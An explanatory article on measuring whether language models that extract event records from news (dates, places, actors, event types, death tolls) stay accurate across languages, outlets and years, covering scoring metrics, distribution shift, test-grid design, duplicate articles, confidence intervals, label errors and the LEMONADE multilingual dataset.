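# Whether language models that extract facts from news stay accurate in other languages, outlets and years

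## Extracting facts from news, and what it means for a score to carry over

Information extraction is the task of turning text into structured data, such as names, the relations between them, or records of who did what, where and when. It suits news because people who study wars, protests or disasters need to turn reports into records before they can count events. Researchers at the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), for example, work from sources in more than 75 languages and publish weekly records. Each record gives a date, a named place with coordinates, the actors, the type of event and the number of reported deaths.

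Older software for extracting facts from news matched words against hand-built dictionaries. Many projects now use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions. Developers typically check the model's accuracy on one sample of articles, then run it on many others in other languages, from other publishers and from later years. Its accuracy on those articles needs separate evidence, because success on test data that resembles the training data has often been a poor guide to success on data that does not, as the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes.

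### One story, five tasks

Take an invented story from an invented country, published on Wednesday 11 March 2026:

> About 300 members of the Dockworkers' Union marched on the port authority in Ostrel, Marovia, on Tuesday over unpaid wages, said the union's leader, Ana Brek. Police fired tear gas to clear the road. The hospital reported no serious injuries.

The simplest task is to find the names and classify each by type, such as person (Ana Brek), organisation (the Dockworkers' Union) or place (Ostrel). Relation extraction then identifies connections between them, such as Brek leading the union.

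Political scientists often want to extract what one actor did to another, called a directed relation. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested models on a coding scheme in which the label depends on the stage of the action. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, holding it counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. The vocabulary is nearly the same for all three, so a model that matches keywords will get two of them wrong.

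The next fact to extract is the type of event. In *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) call the words that signal an event its trigger. Here the trigger is "marched". ACLED's codebook, the written rules its coders follow, lists 25 sub-types of event. The Ostrel march fits "Protest with intervention" because the crowd was peaceful and faced a physical attempt to disperse it, but no one was seriously injured. If a docker had needed hospital treatment, the right answer would probably have been "Excessive force against protesters".

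The event details, which researchers call arguments, fill in the rest of the record with the date, place, participants, crowd size and number of deaths. Some projects drop the fixed list of event types and collect only these details. In *EVENT5Ws*, Sharma, Samal and colleagues (2026) had coders mark the who, what, when, where and why of 10,000 Indian news reports of any kind.

The last task, entity linking, matches an actor in the text to an entry in a database. ACLED names state forces by regime, so "police" in the Ostrel story would have to be matched to something like "Police Forces of Marovia (2021-)", even though nothing in the story gives the year.

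### Copying words and choosing values

An extractor can copy a span, which is a stretch of the article's own words, such as "Tuesday" or "About 300". Or it can give a normalised value, such as 2026-03-10, which it has to work out from "Tuesday" and the publication date. A database needs normalised values, and these may not appear in the text at all. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that records 39,786 conflict events in 20 languages with normalised values. Its record of a mob attack in India shows that the attackers targeted women and that nobody died, although no phrase in the article gives either value directly.

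When the answer is a span of text, a correct answer can score zero because it is worded differently from the reference answer. Two of the coders for EVENT5Ws labelled the same event "protest" and "held a protest march", which an exact comparison treats as disagreement. Google's Gemma 3 model scored 1.6 out of 100 on the "what" of an event when Sharma and colleagues required an exact match, and 32.0 when they gave credit for overlapping words. A fall in an exact-match score between two newspapers may therefore reflect only a difference in house style. Normalised values remove most of this noise, but to produce them the model must also do date arithmetic and tell similar categories apart.

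### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring an extractor means comparing its output with reference labels, which are answers that usually come from human coders. Here is a possible comparison for the Ostrel story.

| Field | Reference label | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | Protest with intervention | Protest with intervention | right |
| Date | 2026-03-10 | 2026-03-11 | wrong |
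| Place | Ostrel | Ostrel | right |
| First actor | Protesters (Marovia) | Protesters (Marovia) | right |
| Associated group | Dockworkers' Union | Dockworkers' Union | right |
| Second actor | Police Forces of Marovia (2021-) | (nothing) | missed |
| Crowd size | medium | medium | right |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | right |

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. The model extracted seven items and six were correct, so precision is 6/7, or 0.86. Recall is the share of all the correct items that the model extracted, which is six out of eight, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.80. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model that extracted only the place would have an F1 of 0.22, with perfect precision but a recall of 0.125.

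The wrong date counts as both a false item and a missing one, while the absent police entry lowers only recall. Other scoring conventions affect F1 more. If the model had called the march a "Peaceful protest" and left the other fields as they are, its F1 would be 0.67 when scored field by field. It would be zero in the end-to-end scoring that Semnani and colleagues use, because a wrong event type there makes every other field wrong too. F1 scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

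Scores also vary by task. On LEMONADE, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 of 79.6 on event types and 84.6 on details other than actors, but the best system built on GPT-4o reached only 45.7 on linking actors to the database. Much stronger models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

Scores over many articles also depend on how they are averaged. Micro averaging pools every decision and computes one score, so common event types dominate. Macro averaging computes a score for each type and gives each the same weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes, 80 of them labelled correctly. Micro F1 is 80.0, but macro F1 is lower, at 75.7, because the model finds only half of one class. When each item gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy.

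Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that two different formulas are called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall across the classes first, then combines the two averages. If a model is given 1,000 protest stories and one battle story, and it labels one protest correctly and calls everything else a battle, the first formula gives about 0.002 and the second about 0.5.

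The number of labels also affects scores. He and colleagues tested four small open models that were given only the label names. The models' average macro F1 was 0.893 when they classified texts as cooperation or conflict, and 0.457 when they classified the same texts into 15 categories.

### Instructions or labelled examples

Zero-shot use means giving the model instructions but no labelled examples of the task. The instructions can be very brief. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) describes an analyst whose whole prompt is "Classify as protest: yes/no", which leaves the definition of a protest to the model. More guidance helps. When He and colleagues added short definitions, their 15-category average rose from 0.457 to 0.574. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the instructions. Supervised training adjusts the model itself using hundreds or thousands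 of labelled examples.

Trained models usually beat zero-shot systems on articles like the ones they were trained on. On the complete LEMONADE task, the best trained model scored 78.4 and the best zero-shot system scored 58.3, about what a model scored after training on between 214 and 1,007 examples. But much of what the trained models had learned was a list of familiar actors. For actors that never occurred in the training set, the best trained model's linking score was 12.6, against 30.4 for the best zero-shot system.

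### The transfer gap

The source setting is the set of languages, outlets and years on which people developed or tested a system. The target setting is the set on which they will use it. The source setting includes the training articles for a trained model, or the articles someone used to test and revise the prompt for a zero-shot model. The transfer gap is the score in the source setting minus the score in the target setting, on the same metric.

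A gap in scores between languages is hard to interpret without a comparison, because articles in some languages may be easier than in others. Semnani and colleagues trained a multilingual model, Aya Expanse, on English articles alone. It scored 71.3 on English and 64.0 over all 20 languages, a gap of 7.3 points that would be larger if the 20 did not include English. The same model trained on all the languages scored 71.6 on English and 78.4 overall, so the non-English articles were on the whole easier, partly because in some languages nearly every event is a peaceful protest. The English-only model scored 14.4 points lower overall than the model trained on all the languages, about twice the 7.3-point gap. Some of that difference may come from having fewer training articles rather than from training only on English.

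### Three ways in which settings differ

Distribution shift is the general name for differences between source and target. The theoretical paper *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats each setting as a joint probability distribution over texts and answers. It tries to bound a model's error in the target by its error in the source plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the standard ways a joint distribution can change.

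The texts can change while the right answer for any given text stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where p(text) changes but p(answer | text) does not. For example, a Marovian tabloid runs the dockers' march under the headline "Gassed for asking to be paid" and doesn't name the union until the ninth paragraph. The correct record is still the one in the table above, but the model has to extract it from unfamiliar prose.

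Label shift is a change in the mix of classes, p(answer), while p(text | answer) stays the same. If war breaks out in Marovia, the share of stories about battles might rise from one in twenty to one in three, while a battle story reads just as it did before.

The right answer can also change while the text stays the same. In this case, called concept shift, p(answer | text) itself differs. ACLED's crowd-size tag is a recent real example. Until July 2026 the tag repeated the source's wording, so the Ostrel march would have been tagged "about 300". ACLED (2026) then replaced the wording with five size bands, applied back to 2019, and the right answer became "medium". Stories that give no turnout are now tagged "small" by default.

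Concept shift also occurs whenever a tester borrows reference labels from a different project. ACLED counts demonstrations of three or more people, while the Mass Mobilization Project requires at least 50, so a march of 40 dockers would appear only in ACLED. Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks and found that they differ on strikes, online protests and violence by protesters, so the correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows depends on the codebook. A dataset on political violence in Pakistan, described in *Codebook LLMs* (2024), excludes non-violent protests. An extractor built to ACLED's rules would score badly against that dataset even if it read every article correctly.

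*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, because the system had no way to learn about them. A language model has the advantage that someone can write the new rule into its instructions, but it is less clear how reliably the model then applies the rule. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook and altered nothing else, 21.2% of the models' answers changed.

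### Harder to read, or already known?

Suppose an extractor scores 0.85 on a large news agency's English stories from 2023 and 0.75 on Marovian stories from 2026. Perhaps the Marovian stories are harder to read. Or perhaps the model's training text covered the events of 2023, so that it partly knew the places and death tolls before it saw the articles, and 0.75 is closer to what it can do by reading. As a rough approximation the two effects add up:

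transfer gap = (reading score in source − reading score in target) + (boost from memory in source − boost from memory in target)

The problems these terms describe need different responses. If the problem is reading, the 0.85 still holds for the news agency, and labelled Marovian examples may help. But if the model relied on memory, the 0.85 didn't measure how well it reads, and it will also score lower on the agency's stories from next month.

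Prior knowledge is what a model learned in training about events, people, places and labels, rather than from the article. Some of it is useful and legitimate, since a coder who had never heard of tear gas would struggle with the Ostrel story. It does harm when it conflicts with the text or the codebook. For example, an article from the first day of a disaster may report seven deaths when the model learned in training that the final toll was twelve. The right answer for that article is seven. Prior knowledge of what a label usually means can also conflict with the codebook. A hunger strike is a protest in ordinary English, but ACLED doesn't count it as one. Using an invented story like the one from Ostrel rules out memory of the event, but not assumptions about the labels. Researchers can also detect memory in other ways, such as asking for the answer without showing the article.

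Whether a model could have read about an event depends first on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. This date can be imprecise. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to July 2025 but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. One model can also have several partial cutoffs, and *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be because developers train models in stages.

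According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events after its developer's stated cutoff. Without web search, it can't know about events after its release date unless the developer later adds news to its standing instructions or changes the model under the same name. A tester who wants events that the model cannot remember should therefore use ones from after its release and switch off web search. But stories about those events will also have new actors and perhaps a different mix of classes, so a lower score on them could be due to the model being unable to rely on memory, to harder text, or to both.

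## Building a test set that separates language, outlet and year

Suppose a team has developed an extractor on an English daily's stories from 2019 and plans to run it on an Arabic news agency's stories from 2025. The team labels a sample from each, and the extractor scores 0.88 on the daily and 0.70 on the agency. The team now has good evidence that the extractor will do worse on the agency's stories, but can't tell why from these scores, because the language, outlet and year all changed together. Arabic training examples would help if the language were the problem, but much less if the cause were a new war with unfamiliar actors.

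### From the intended use to a grid of cells

The design starts with a written statement of which facts the extractor has to record, from which publishers, languages and dates, and what people will do with the records. The intended use determines the metric, since a date that is one day out is acceptable in monthly counts of battles but not in a chronology of a siege. It also determines which articles belong in the test. If the extractor will process everything an agency publishes, the test should include articles such as football results and budget debates, because the extractor may record some of them as protests. Semnani and colleagues built their dataset from articles that already had a recorded event, so it can't be used to measure how often a system invents an event where there is none.

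The team then lists its cells. A cell is one combination of language, kind of outlet and year, so two languages, two kinds of outlet and two years make eight cells. Here are invented scores for all eight.

| Outlet | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English daily | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| English agency | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Arabic daily | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Arabic agency | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Compared with the English daily in 2019, changing only the year lowers the score by 4 points, changing only the language lowers it by 8, and changing only the outlet, from daily to agency, raises it by 2. If these effects simply added up, the Arabic agency would score 0.78 in 2025. It scores 0.70, so there is a further 8-point drop, called an interaction, that appears only in that combination. Perhaps the agency switched to a terser format in 2023 or started covering a different conflict.

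Testing only single changes from the English daily would have missed the interaction, so the test should include the target cell whatever else the budget allows. Four cells are enough to get from source to target by changing one factor at a time: English daily 2019, English daily 2025, English agency 2025 and Arabic agency 2025. Along that path, the score falls 4 points, rises 2 and then falls 16. The 16-point drop comes from moving from English to Arabic among agencies in 2025, and a team would need the other four cells to learn that the drop was only 8 points in 2019.

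Within each cell, the team draws articles at random from the whole period, because one big story can fill a week's news. The team keeps the model version, instructions, codebook and scoring script the same for every cell.

Language is the hardest factor to change alone, since few publishers print the same story in two languages. An agency with editions in both is the best source, because the publisher, the date and often the event stay the same. Otherwise the team can translate articles from its test set, but translation can itself create a gap in scores. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested models on the same 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. OpenAI's GPT5 scored 97.6 in English and 80.0 in French. About 10 points of the difference came from a scoring script that misread French number formatting, such as "2.000" for two thousand. Correcting faulty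 questions, many of them mistranslated, raised the French score by a further 8.4 points. After both corrections the gap was 1.2 points, or three problems. The same formatting error could affect crowd sizes and death tolls in news.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that translation errors mainly shift absolute scores and affect system rankings less. A translated test set is therefore reasonable for choosing between two extractors but less suitable for measuring a transfer gap, which is a difference between absolute scores. A translated article also keeps the structure an English-speaking journalist gave it, so it tests an extractor on the language but not on how Arabic journalists write.

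### When the mix of events changes

Two cells can differ in their mix of events even when the team has matched them on everything it controls. Suppose an extractor labels 95% of protest stories and 60% of battle stories correctly. In a cell with 90% protests and 10% battles, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. In a cell with 40% protests and 60% battles, it is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74. The 17.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of stories, since the extractor is equally accurate on each type in both cells.

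To remove the effect, the team computes accuracy separately for each event type and then averages with the same weights in every cell.

| Protests / battles | Accuracy | Accuracy reweighted to 50/50 | Always answering with the commoner type | Margin over that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.74 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The gap disappears when the cells have the same mix of events. The last two columns give the majority-class baseline, which is the score of a program that ignores the article and always gives the most common answer. The extractor scores higher in the protest-heavy cell but beats the baseline there by only 1.5 points, so in one sense it performs worse there. This matters for real data because nearly every event is a peaceful protest in some of the languages that Semnani and colleagues cover.

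Reweighting shows whether the extractor got worse at its task. The figure of 0.74 is still the right one for estimating how many errors to expect in the battle-heavy cell.

Often both things change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula for splitting the total:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error, 0 is the source, 1 is the target, and Z is the average error for cases of a given kind. The bracketed part keeps the source's error rate for each kind of case and changes only the mix. The remainder is the change in those error rates, averaged over the target's mix. If accuracy on battles also fell from 0.60 to 0.50, the target score would be 0.68, a drop of 23.5 points, with 17.5 from the change in mix and 6 from worse performance on battles.

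*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that the method resembles the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have long used to explain income differences between groups. The split depends on the weights. Worse performance on battles would account for 1 point instead of 6 if the team averaged it over the source's mix, where battles are rare. Publishing the accuracy for each event type lets readers calculate the split either way.

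F1 needs more care because precision depends on the mix of events, even when the extractor behaves the same way. Suppose we take 1,000 stories from each cell and the extractor calls every mislabelled protest a battle. In the protest-heavy cell, it finds 60 of 100 battles and mislabels 45 protests as battles, for a precision of 0.57 and a battle F1 of 0.59. In the battle-heavy cell, it finds 360 of 600 battles and mislabels 20 protests, for a precision of 0.95 and a battle F1 of 0.73. Battle F1 therefore rises by about 15 points from the first cell to the second, while accuracy falls by 17.5 points.

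*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes fixing a reference share of positives, π₀, and multiplying the false alarms by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the share in the sample. With π = 0.1 and π₀ = 0.6, the factor is 0.074, so the 45 false alarms become 3.3, precision becomes 0.95, and the two F1 scores agree. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that macro precision changes with the class mix while macro recall does not. Here, macro recall is 0.775 in both cells.

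Reweighting increases the margin of error when one event type is rare. If a cell of 100 articles contains only ten battles, those ten carry half the weight in a 50/50 average, and the margin grows from about 5 points to about 15. With 50 battles and 50 protests, it would be about 7. The team can't know the event types before labelling, but it can find likely battle stories with a keyword search. It then has to record each article's chance of selection and weight the articles accordingly.

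### Copies, rewrites and several reports of one event

News articles are much less independent of one another than most test items. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets. They linked 18.9% of the articles to at least one. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so lacked many of the matching articles. They labelled 150 of the linked pairs and found that 123 were real copies. Of these, 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and most of the others were syndicated pieces or press releases.

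Copies cause problems in two places. The first is the split between development articles, which the team uses to train the model or revise its prompt, and test articles. If an agency story is in the development set and a reprint is in the test set, the team has in effect tuned the extractor on a test item.

Separate reports of one event cause a milder version of the same problem. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) describes a collection with more than 100 articles from over 60 sources about one trade accord, all within two days. A model trained on one of these articles can use the event to predict the labels of the rest. How much this inflates a score varies a lot. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compared random splits with chronological ones. For news about clinical trials, the score was about four times as high on the random split as on the chronological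 one, and it was near zero on a final locked test. For news about mergers, the chronological split did not lower the score.

Reprinted stories also affect the comparison between outlets. If 30% of a regional paper's stories are reprints from an agency that the source outlet also uses, a 10-point gap on the paper's own reporting will shrink to about 7 points across all its stories. Both figures are useful, so the team should mark the reprints and report scores with and without them.

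Matching text can find copies that have been shortened but can miss those that have been reworded. Metales and colleagues compared articles by their overlapping runs of five words. This caught 92% of reprints from which they had cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. Human editors also reword stories, including across languages. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, matched English stories from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. They report that 52% of the stories reused material, but the counts they list, 387 of 1,037, give 37%. Under 5% of the links matched one sentence with one sentence. The rest merged or divided the foreign agencies' sentences, and a search for identical wording would miss most of them.

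Grouping articles by event is safer. The team uses the place, the event type and a window of a few days to group all articles about the same event, then adds any near-copies found by a text search. It assigns each whole group to either development or test. Mistakenly merging two different protests does little harm, but splitting one protest between development and test contaminates the test. Within the test set, the same event can still appear in several cells, which helps because the event types then match automatically.

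### How many articles a cell needs

If a score is the share of answers that are right, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of articles. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At an accuracy of 0.80, the margin is 7.8 points with 100 articles and 3.9 points with 400, so halving the margin requires labelling four times as many articles.

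Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulated tests that with 100 items, this formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model gets every item right. They recommend the Wilson interval, a small correction that standard statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87 for 80 right out of 100, and from 0.76 to 0.84 for 320 out of 400.

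The gap between two cells' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores are uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two independent cells as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the extractor scores 0.85 in one cell and 0.75 in the other, this is the standard error of the 0.10 gap.

| Articles in each cell | Margin on the gap | 95% interval for a gap of 0.10 |
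|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.055 | 0.045 to 0.155 |

With 100 articles per cell, a 10-point gap between two cells could be due to chance. A grid of 36 such cells requires labelling 3,600 articles, and most of the comparisons people will want to make would still be inconclusive. Using fewer, larger cells is usually better.

Pairing reports of the same event also reduces the variance of the gap by 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r, where r is the correlation between the paired scores. Miller recommends pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same formula applies to one extractor on two reports of the same event. If each cell has 100 articles about the same 100 events and r is 0.5, the margin drops from 11 points to about 8, and the interval for the gap becomes 0.02 to 0.18.

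All of this assumes that the articles within a cell are independent, which they aren't if several describe one event. If a riot is confusing, with two dates and three death tolls, its facts are hard to extract from any newspaper that covers it. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, gives the correction that survey statisticians use. Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If 400 articles cover 100 events, four to each, and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large. The cell then gives the same precision as 160 independent articles, and the margin of error at 0.80 accuracy is 6.2 points instead of 3.9. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

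A practical way to compute the interval is to resample events. A program draws events at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, includes every article about an event each time that event is drawn, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This method works for F1 and for reweighted scores, whose intervals have no simple formula. To compute an interval for the gap between two cells that share events, the program uses the same draw of events for both cells, which preserves the pairing.

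Adjusting for grouping works less well when events are few. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for such methods, and Bowyer and colleagues found that below a few hundred items the adjusted intervals were still too narrow. The number of outlets matters for the same reason. If every Arabic article comes from one agency, the interval describes only that agency. A claim about Arabic agencies in general needs many of them, and few projects can include enough for a trustworthy interval.

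### Reference labels that create a gap

If the labels in one cell contain more errors, the extractor scores lower there even when its answers are just as good as elsewhere. Suppose it is right 90% of the time in both English and Arabic, but 2% of the English labels and 12% of the Arabic labels are wrong. If its answers never match a wrong label, it will score 88% in English and 79% in Arabic.

A correct label can also include details that the article doesn't give. ACLED's researchers build one record per event, often from several sources, so any single story may lack some of what is in the record. Semnani and colleagues therefore relabelled every location in their dataset with the most specific place that the article's text supports. Without that step, an extractor would be marked wrong for missing a village that the coders had identified from a map.

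Death tolls are worse for scoring extractors, because ACLED's figure can differ from the one in the article. Under ACLED's codebook, coders record "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100, take the lowest figure when sources differ, and enter 0 when a report doesn't mention deaths. If a report gives one toll for several days of fighting, coders divide it among the days. They also revise figures when better information arrives, sometimes years later. Suppose a news agency reports nine deaths within the hour, a weekly paper later reports fourteen, and the final record is fourteen. An extractor that copies each article faithfully is marked wrong on the agency and right on the weekly, which looks like a difference between outlets. Revisions can also create an apparent difference between years, because the records for 2019 have had years of corrections and last month's have had none.

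Event types raise a similar problem. When a peaceful march turns into clashes on the same day, ACLED records a single riot. An article filed before the clashes describes only the march, so "peaceful protest" is the correct answer for that article even though it doesn't match the ACLED record.

The remedy is to have people relabel the articles, using only the input the extractor is given and the same codebook in every cell. Two of them should independently label at least part of each cell. Their agreement shows how much of a gap between cells could be due to the model. If a second coder matches the reference labels on 92% of English articles and 82% of Arabic ones, a 10-point drop in the model's score from English to Arabic is the same as the drop expected from a careful human.

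Coders will disagree on some labels however good they are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in three re-coded studies, the human coders disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed with one another. This suggests that the texts and the rules were hard to interpret, for the experts as well as the coders.

### Auditing the codebook

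When an extractor disagrees with a label, the fault may lie in the written rules. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that looks for such faults before anyone uses the extractor at scale. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a labelled development sample and compute precision, recall and F1 for each class. Pick out the class with the lowest F1, if it is clearly lowest, and the class with the largest gap between precision and recall, if the gap is clearly more than noise.
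2. Tabulate which labels the model confuses with which.
3. For each frequent confusion, review five to ten articles beside the codebook and decide where the disagreement comes from.
4. Rewrite only the entries that have a repairable defect, one at a time.
5. Score the original and each revised version on held-out articles that played no part in the earlier steps.

The third step sorts each confusion into one of four sources.

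| What the reviewer finds | Source of the disagreement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Improve the prompt or the model |
| The rule clearly supports the model's answer, or similar articles have different labels | Reference-label issue | Document it and leave the rule alone |
| The rule is vague, incomplete or contradictory, but the existing concept can settle the case | Codebook defect | Rewrite the entry |
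| Only a new criterion could settle the case | Substantive issue | Refer it to a subject expert |

Tai and Li applied the audit to the dataset on political violence in Pakistan, whose short reports fall into 12 classes. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and gave it no labelled examples. The model did worst on "Other", with an F1 of 0.40 on the 573 development reports, and labelled 30% of the true "Other" cases as assassinations. The review found two defects. The codebook defined "Other" mostly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and a note under "Assassination" applied that label when a body was found with bullet wounds, without mentioning whether the victim had been singled out. Tai and Li added conditions a report must meet to count as "Other" and limited "Assassination" to cases where the victim was targeted.

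On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 (95% interval for the gain: 0.031 to 0.185). "Riot" rose from 0.725 to 0.771, although nobody had edited its entry. The gain for "Assassination", from 0.746 to 0.779, could be due to chance. Macro F1 hardly changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, and recall on government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26. So the revision improved classification at the boundary it targeted but did little for the codebook as a whole. Tai and Li say that a higher F1 shows that the model reproduces the reference labels better, but doesn't prove that the new rule is right.

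The class for attacks on civilians also had inconsistent labels. Six nearly identical reports describe security forces destroying the hideouts or houses of suspected militants or outlaws. Three are labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups. The model chose armed groups all six times, so it scored 50% even though its answers were consistent. If such reports are common in one outlet and rare in another, the inconsistent labels alone will produce a gap in accuracy between the two outlets.

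The most worrying result for a transfer test comes from the paper's other codebook, which classifies statements about European Union summits by who gets the credit or the blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team apparently never wrote down much of what it knew. A project that keeps its experienced English coders and gives the same codebook to new Arabic coders should expect a similar gap. The Arabic labels will be noisier, which will make the extractor seem to have trouble with Arabic. Training the two groups together helps, as does having bilingual coders label some articles in both languages.

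Tai and Li didn't compare languages or outlets, but the audit can be extended to a grid. The team runs the first three steps on a development sample from each cell and checks whether the same confusions appear in every cell. A confusion found only in the Arabic cells may come from the translation of the codebook. Tai and Li also offer a rule of thumb for the size of the held-out sample. The revision has to correct about eight articles for an improvement in recall to be detectable, so if the error affects a share p of a class, the sample needs about 8/p articles from that class. If the error affects 8% of battle stories, for example, the sample needs about 100 of them. The rule assumes that the revision introduces no new errors, so it gives a minimum.

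### When a model supplies the labels

Labelling thousands of articles in several languages by hand is expensive, and a strong model can do it very cheaply. But its labels are an unsafe reference if it makes mistakes similar to the extractor's. In the Pakistani data, Llama mislabelled nine of 50 assassinations as "Other". Google's Gemma, a model from a different company, mislabelled 14, including eight of Llama's nine. If Gemma had supplied the reference labels, those eight errors would have been scored as correct, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

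Model-generated labels are also unreliable when the labelling model's accuracy varies across languages, outlets or years, because the test is meant to measure the same variation in the extraction model. If both models are weaker in Arabic, the gap between Arabic and other languages will look too small if they fail on the same articles and too large if they fail on different ones. A labelling model trained on text about the events of 2019 distorts comparisons between years in the same way.

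A larger sample doesn't fix this. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups of texts. Even the best model led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the risk was highest when the true difference was close to the significance threshold. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding model labels without a statistical correction raised it to between 30% and 40%. Today's models are considerably stronger, so these rates are probably lower now. But a transfer gap is also a difference between groups of texts, and a few points of uneven label error are enough to create or hide one.

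Models can still do much of the supporting work, such as searching for likely battle stories, suggesting which articles describe the same event, and drafting labels for people to check. The checkers should label the articles without seeing the drafts, because coders tend to accept a plausible draft. Metales and colleagues had an AI assistant draft the labels for their pairs of articles. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's answers, and they agreed with the drafts about as well as they agreed with each other.

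## Testing on other languages

Few projects can pay expert coders in more than two or three languages. Semnani and colleagues instead built LEMONADE from records that ACLED's 200 or so regional experts had already written, and it covered more languages than any earlier event dataset. Scores on it are easy to misread, though, because an article's language tends to vary with its country, its publisher and the kinds of events it reports.

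### The LEMONADE dataset

Semnani and colleagues took the 344,116 events that ACLED recorded from January 2024 to January 2025 and fetched the news articles behind them, leaving out social media posts. In each language they removed some events of the most common types, and they kept only languages with at least 500 events. The dataset has 39,786 articles in 20 languages about events in 171 countries, and each article is paired with a record of its main event only. The training articles cover events from January to March 2024 and the test articles cover later ones, so a trained model's score also reflects how well it handles slightly later news. There are 4,593 training articles in English but only 175 in Japanese. Fifteen languages have 500 test articles each, and the other five have between 272 and 439.

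ACLED's labels are good. Another researcher who knows the region checks each record, then a regional manager does, then a central team. When ACLED's staff rechecked 1,265 randomly chosen events, they found a wrong event type in 5 and a missing actor in 32. But the manager and the central team work mainly from English summaries, so if a coder misread a Burmese article and wrote the mistake into the summary, they would probably miss it.

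The dataset has three subtasks. Event detection covers 25 event types, argument extraction covers every detail except the actors, and entity linking matches the actors to a database of 10,707 entries. In the last two, the system is given the correct event type. In the end-to-end test, it uses the type it predicted.

### Event types by language

GPT-4o, given only a list of event types and their descriptions, scored 79.6 on event detection across all 20 languages. Its scores ranged from 71.4 in Burmese to 90.1 in Dutch, a spread of 18.7 points. The spread was 40.2 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 61.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This table gives the scores for each language, ordered by the score from always answering with that language's most common event type.

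| Language | Always the commonest type | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.8 | 73.8 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 82.6 |
| Burmese | 19.0 | 71.4 | 51.6 | 37.8 | 66.2 |
| Russian | 23.2 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 45.4 | 83.2 |
| French | 29.8 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 51.8 | 79.6 |
| English | 31.0 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 80.4 |
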